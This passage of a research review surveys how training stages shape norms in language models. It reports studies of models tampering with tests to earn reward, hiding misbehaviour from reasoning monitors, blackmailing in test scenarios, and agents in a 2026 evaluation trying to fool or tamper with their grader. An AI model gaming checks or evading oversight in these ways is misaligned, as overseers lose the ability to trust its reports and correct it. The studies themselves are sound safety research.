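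The base model's 99% contribution rate probably did not reflect a norm. DeepSeekMath's base version contributed equally often whether each point contributed returned 0.8 or 0.4 points to the contributor. When a prompt records 40 rounds in which everyone contributed, another contribution is the likely continuation. Other base models settled at different rates. OLMo-3's base version contributed 20% of the time on average at the most generous setting, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs, as one might expect if the model tended to repeat early moves.

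The final 4% was a poor strategy even for a self-interested player. In a group of three with a return of 0.8, each player earns 2.4 points a round if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. The model was supposed to maximise its long-run points and had good reason to expect more rounds, yet it behaved as if each round were the last. A model that had learned to find the best answer to an isolated problem might make this mistake.

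Reward can also raise cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed another model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. After preference training, reinforcement learning for instruction following raised the family's average cooperation in both one-shot and repeated play.

Longer memory also reduced cooperation in trained models. Across six games and all seven model families, showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 after instruction tuning and 11 after the last training stage tested. The difference between 8 and 11 points was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that trained models may stop cooperating after a partner defects and then fail to start again.

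The ranking of training stages can depend on the type of game. On average, models contributed 8.6 points more often after the last stage than after instruction tuning in one-shot public goods games, but 0.8 points less often in repeated play. Results differed widely between model families, but this reversal is another reason to be careful with one-shot results.

### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared the Instruct versions of OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B with the Think versions, which are trained in extended reasoning. In each case, somebody witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault committed by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. The model answers whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would report it.

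If the study lists its results in the same order as its models, the smaller Think model said it would report in 99% of cases, compared with 60% for the smaller Instruct model. The larger Think model said it would report less often than its Instruct version (53% against 61%), even though it judged reporting to be right more often (84% against 77%). Reasoning training had no consistent effect on willingness to report a friend or a stranger. Model size seems to have mattered more for predictions about people. Both small models predicted that people would report in roughly three-quarters of cases, while both large models predicted it in about one in eight.

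This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task reward, because the two versions are alternatives rather than successive stages, and the Instruct version of OLMo-3 also went through some task-reward training. Reblitz-Richardson and Ziaei compared models immediately before and after task-reward training and found hardly any change in the effect of pressure on rule-breaking or in the variety of predictions about people. In the Psych-201 comparisons, the gap in predicting human behaviour was only slightly larger for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned ones. So the large changes come from a few games and model families, and the closest comparisons mostly show small changes.

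### Social behaviour that grows under an accuracy reward

Reward for correct answers can also make a model's writing more social. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model, on a puzzle called Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

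where the format term only checked that the reasoning and the answer were inside the right tags. Nothing in it favoured any style of reasoning.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model's reasoning came to resemble a conversation. At step 40, it was working mechanically through combinations. By step 120, it was calling itself "we", writing "Again no luck", and proposing alternatives. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four conversational behaviours. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between perspectives became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer. Reconciliation of conflicting views hardly increased.

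This pattern is roughly what the theory of reward training predicts. A model is more likely to find the answer if its output includes questions about whether a sum works and objections when it doesn't. Reconciliation has little use in Countdown, because a sum that misses the target should be thrown away rather than combined with a competing one.

Two further experiments suggest that the conversational style itself helped. In one, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on correct solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, before reward training. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version had reached 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. In the other, they took a model distilled from R1 and strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy on Countdown rose from 27% to 55%.

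But if these behaviours raise success, they aren't part of the normative layer. A model that objects to its own arithmetic has learned a useful technique, probably from records of people arguing, and may be no more likely to object when a colleague leaves out a header. These conversations also happen within one model's reasoning, so they aren't evidence of how it treats others.

Finished reasoning models do reconcile views more. On 8,262 problems of many kinds, R1's reasoning was 19 percentage points more likely than V3's to include reconciliation, after adjusting for length. That might reflect the wider range of problems, some of which require a compromise between ideas, or other parts of R1's training. The small experiment on Qwen is better evidence of the accuracy reward's effect because it varied only that reward.

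### When breaking a rule earns the reward

The rewards discussed so far did not depend on following norms, but a faulty check can reward breaking them. A model asked to make a program pass its tests might tamper with the tests and earn the same reward as for an honest solution. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks.

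This is more serious than the gradual loss of a courtesy, because a norm could weaken without ever having come up in training. The effect may spread from one behaviour to another because the same weights produce both. It may also spread because human text often portrays people who cheat in one setting as dishonest in general, so a model rewarded for cheating may come to write like such a person. In that case, the better norms might still be in the model, but training would have selected a character who ignores them.

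This kind of spread can happen without reward. Affonso cites work in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produced misconduct in unrelated areas. Penalising misconduct may not solve the problem either. In an experiment that Brennan and colleagues also describe, Baker and colleagues penalised misbehaviour that was visible in models' written reasoning. Under strong enough training, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

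In the summer of 2026, several hundred AI agents in a capability evaluation at OpenAI took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Brennan and colleagues summarise it, an independent investigation by Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The investigators also recorded agents that refused or held back, and some that helped others with nothing to gain. The incident does not reveal what caused either kind of behaviour. The tampering could come from reward training, or from human text, which also contains plenty of cheating. The restraint and unrewarded help could come from norms learned from people, or from preference training. To identify the cause, researchers would have to test versions of the same model from before and after reward training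 in the same situation.

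## What makes a norm last through later training?

A developer who wants a model to keep a norm can try to teach the norm before post-training begins. In recent experiments on this, researchers add texts at an early stage, train the model further, and measure how much of the texts' effect remains. The design is useful, but the experiments mostly concern how an AI should behave, such as whether it deceives its supervisors, and not conventions like the comment header.

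### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn how an AI behaves partly from text about AI, much of which describes AI deceiving people or seizing power. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens but with different text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most such text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation and either gives in or behaves well.

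They then gave the base models short scenarios with two options, such as building a successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
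|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Filtering left little training data about AIs facing such choices, while the added documents also explained why the AI rejected the bad option.

All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad option in 34% of article questions, and the model with the good examples did so in 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of the effect survived, though this figure is rough because the prompts before and after differed. The gap shrank only because the ordinary model improved.

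The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target a bad behaviour that the model has already learned a lot about.

Choosing between two written options is closer to saying what an AI would do than to doing it. The post-training also didn't include a task reward, and the theory predicts that norms that reduce success are least likely to last when there is one.

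### What survives task reward

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, added that stage. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They then gave it midtraining, which is training between pretraining and post-training, on 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about misbehaving ones, and a third had no midtraining. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

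On the original scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic chat tests, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems it can only pass by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

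The final scores would look the same if the documents had never affected the model's behaviour as an agent, so they don't necessarily show that reward training erased a norm. Scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except one about blackmail, so task reward did not simply make conduct worse. Both copies trained on documents about AI conduct scored at least as well as the third on the chat tests. Perhaps the subject of the documents matters more than whether the AIs in them behave well.

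In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a more lasting effect. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Training on these documents together with fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

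However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. The two companies' documents also differed, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's result lasted longer because of what the model read or because later rewards supported it.

### A charter and 164 counterexamples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with a norm. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter with rules such as giving priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Another describes clerks who choose the cheapest crews.

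Researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, each on 190 million tokens of documents about either a charter or profit. After instruction tuning, they fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments for which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same answer, then tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined what each model learned from the same ambiguous examples.

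The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

The first model mostly stopped following the norm. It could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, so interviews alone would not have revealed the change.

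But 2% makes the counterexamples sound weaker than they were. The other 98% fitted both motives equally well, so they gave no evidence about which one was right. Suppose a learner starts out believing, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that it should follow the charter, and each counterexample is nine times as likely if it should minimise the price. After n counterexamples, the odds in favour of the charter are

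$$\frac{1000}{9^n}$$

which falls below 1 at the fourth. Networks don't update their weights by this rule, but it shows why a large body of earlier text need not outweigh a few clear demonstrations. Real post-training could easily include a few per cent of tasks in which cutting a corner earns the reward.

The later training method also mattered. In another model, Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents gave an uplift of 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. When this model reasoned before answering, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

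### Rules that later training leaves out

Developers can't demonstrate every norm, so they hope that a model will keep the ones that post-training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by post-training models on examples that used only five of a charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had earlier been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

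They also invented "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language, and this is the test most similar to the comment header. Python 4 requires capital letters for Boolean operators such as AND, and underscores in large numbers, as in 12_000. A program that breaks either rule produces a warning but still runs. The models were first trained on up to 200 million tokens about the language, with more for larger models. They were then fine-tuned on up to 1,024 examples, most of them correct programs that didn't use these two rules or two others. Models of every size became worse at following the four rules during fine-tuning.

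As far as the design shows, the fine-tuning programs left out the two rules that only cause warnings but did not break them. A convention may therefore fade just because later training leaves it out. However, the published result combines these two rules with two that affect what a program does, so the decline might not apply to the rules that only cause warnings. Baines and colleagues also used a single training run per condition in most of their experiments.

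### Training models to break norms

A more direct way to test a norm is to train against it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Norm*, using about 2,900 everyday rules about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a collection based on Reddit posts. GPT-5 mini wrote an opposite rule and action for each. The researchers took three models with 9 to 12 billion weights and fine-tuned one copy of each on the original rules and another on the reversed ones. The training was light, running for at most 300 steps and changing only a small set of added weights.

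The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as an addiction, and must decide whether to keep the secret or reveal it. The untrained models tended to favour safety and transparency. The copies trained on reversed rules justified concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences, sometimes in respectable language such as "setting boundaries".

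System prompts could suppress this pattern, and could also bring out norm-breaking in models that hadn't been given this fine-tuning. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the default behaviour without removing the alternative, much as preference training seems to do.

The reversed training texts were full of self-interested reasoning, so the models' coherent, self-interested reasoning is less surprising than it sounds. Judging by the reported effect size, a random reversed text was more self-interested than a random original about 93% of the time. The models probably learned the excuses along with the actions. Nguyen and colleagues describe keeping the secret as the safe option when they set up the dilemma, but treat concealment as a sign of misalignment in the results. Because of this inconsistency, the models' reasons are easier to interpret than counts of their choices.

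### Do models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for why post-training is easy to undo. They call it elasticity, the tendency of a tuned model to return to its pretraining behaviour when someone fine-tunes it further. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. When new data disturb it, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

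$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how far the model moves away from it. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, as the weaker one stretches further. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and alignment training used 1 billion, the same disturbance moves the model 2,000 times as far from the alignment data.

To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the first training scored higher at first, but lost their advantage faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples.)

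This contradicts the counting policy of Brennan and colleagues, under which a disposition that took longer to form takes longer to reverse. However, the second round trained the models directly towards unsafe answers or negative reviews, so it doesn't quite test whether they return to pretraining behaviour. The new data alone could cause a drop, though that doesn't easily explain why the models with more of the first training ended up worse. Further training on neutral text would be a cleaner test.

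In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by the others. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on one dataset. They take this to mean that going back is easier than going forward. But the two directions used different answers as targets, and the earlier version's answers may have been easier to predict.

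If the theory is right, norms found throughout the pretraining text should last much better than those taught in a short stage afterwards. But the theory pools all the data regardless of order, so it gives a reason to teach a norm with a lot of text but no reason to teach it early. Even the amount of text may matter less than the theory suggests. Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens of midtraining and found that changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

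### Should norms come first?

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that developers should teach values from the first token. They think current pretraining produces a mixture of everyone who wrote the text, and that post-training then adds a thin layer of values that is easy to remove. They propose rewriting the training text as the experience of one continuous "I". A novel would begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", and a lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The material would progress from simple to complex, as it does for a child. They expect this to make a model's skills and values much harder to separate.

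Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that the norms had become attached to a character that the model did not always play. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

But the proposal includes no experiments, and the available evidence on timing is not encouraging. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time. The model that saw such examples throughout base-model training, and over ten times as many tokens of them, chose it 13.2% of the time.

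Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The material included harmful passages rewritten with an explanation of the danger, and refusals of harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest models. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting after 20% was best. Starting immediately worked better only with a generation method that discards continuations the model flags as harmful.

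Models that started on safety material earlier also got more of it in total, although more material did not consistently make models safer. The experiment counts against a simple rule that earlier is better. But it can't show what early values add compared with none, because before the safety material was introduced, all the models were trained only on text that the researchers had screened as safe, rather than on the unfiltered web.

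Another objection is the amount of computing required. Each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, and K2-Horizon's largest model trained on roughly 27 times as much text. If developers teach norms from the start, they must repeat all of that training to correct a mistake, rather than one short stage at the end. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires rewriting an enormous corpus, probably with existing models, and choosing values before training begins. They also accept that the resulting model may adapt less easily to different roles. This could be a particular problem for conventions, because a model needs to know the habits of many communities to follow the right one, and it learns them from the mixture of writers that Aydin and colleagues want to replace.

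### Rules or reasons

AI companies have moved towards explaining the norms they want. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that explaining the company's intentions and reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values and dropped much of its detailed style guidance.

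Kutasov and colleagues have the most direct evidence that reasons help. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have acted unethically but didn't. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma, worked just as well and carried over better to other tests. This result depended on having Claude rewrite the advice to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%. However, the rewriting could have improved more than the reasons.

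These comparisons show that reasons help a model learn a norm and apply it in new situations, but the researchers measured the results without further training, so they don't establish whether an explained norm lasts longer. Their reinforcement learning experiment included later training, but it compared models with and without constitution documents, not explained rules with bare ones. Baines and colleagues cite a study of constitutional midtraining by Desiree Cho and others, which found weaker benefits when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after supervised fine-tuning. So training on principles may not be enough to protect a norm under pressure.

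Explaining the reasons for a norm should also help least when the norm is a convention. A model that understands why honesty matters can work out how to be honest in a new situation, but it can't deduce from any principle what a particular team wants in its comment header. A developer could instead explain why a team's rules are worth following even when they seem pointless. The model would still have to find out what the rules are, and the experiments with hidden rules suggest that models struggle to do this.

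### Rewarding conduct during reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep teaching a norm while they train for success. In Brennan and colleagues' small networks, continuing to learn from old human judgments preserved most of the good conduct that the newer rewards would otherwise have erased. The closest evidence for language models comes from Anthropic's harmlessness training, which rewards a model for responding well to harmful requests.

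Kutasov and colleagues added more complex system prompts and descriptions of software tools to some of these training conversations to make them more varied. The requests didn't need the tools, and the users' messages stayed the same, yet the model's behavior improved faster in tests where it acted as an agent. Earlier training was almost entirely plain chat, so the model may have learned to behave well only in that kind of conversation. This would resemble the error in de Haan's driving network, which linked braking to the dashboard light.

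This suggests that rewards for good conduct need to cover the kinds of situations the model will work in. The comparison varied only the harmlessness tasks, so it doesn't show how much of this reward would preserve a norm in a training run dominated by coding and mathematics. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other tasks reward cheating.
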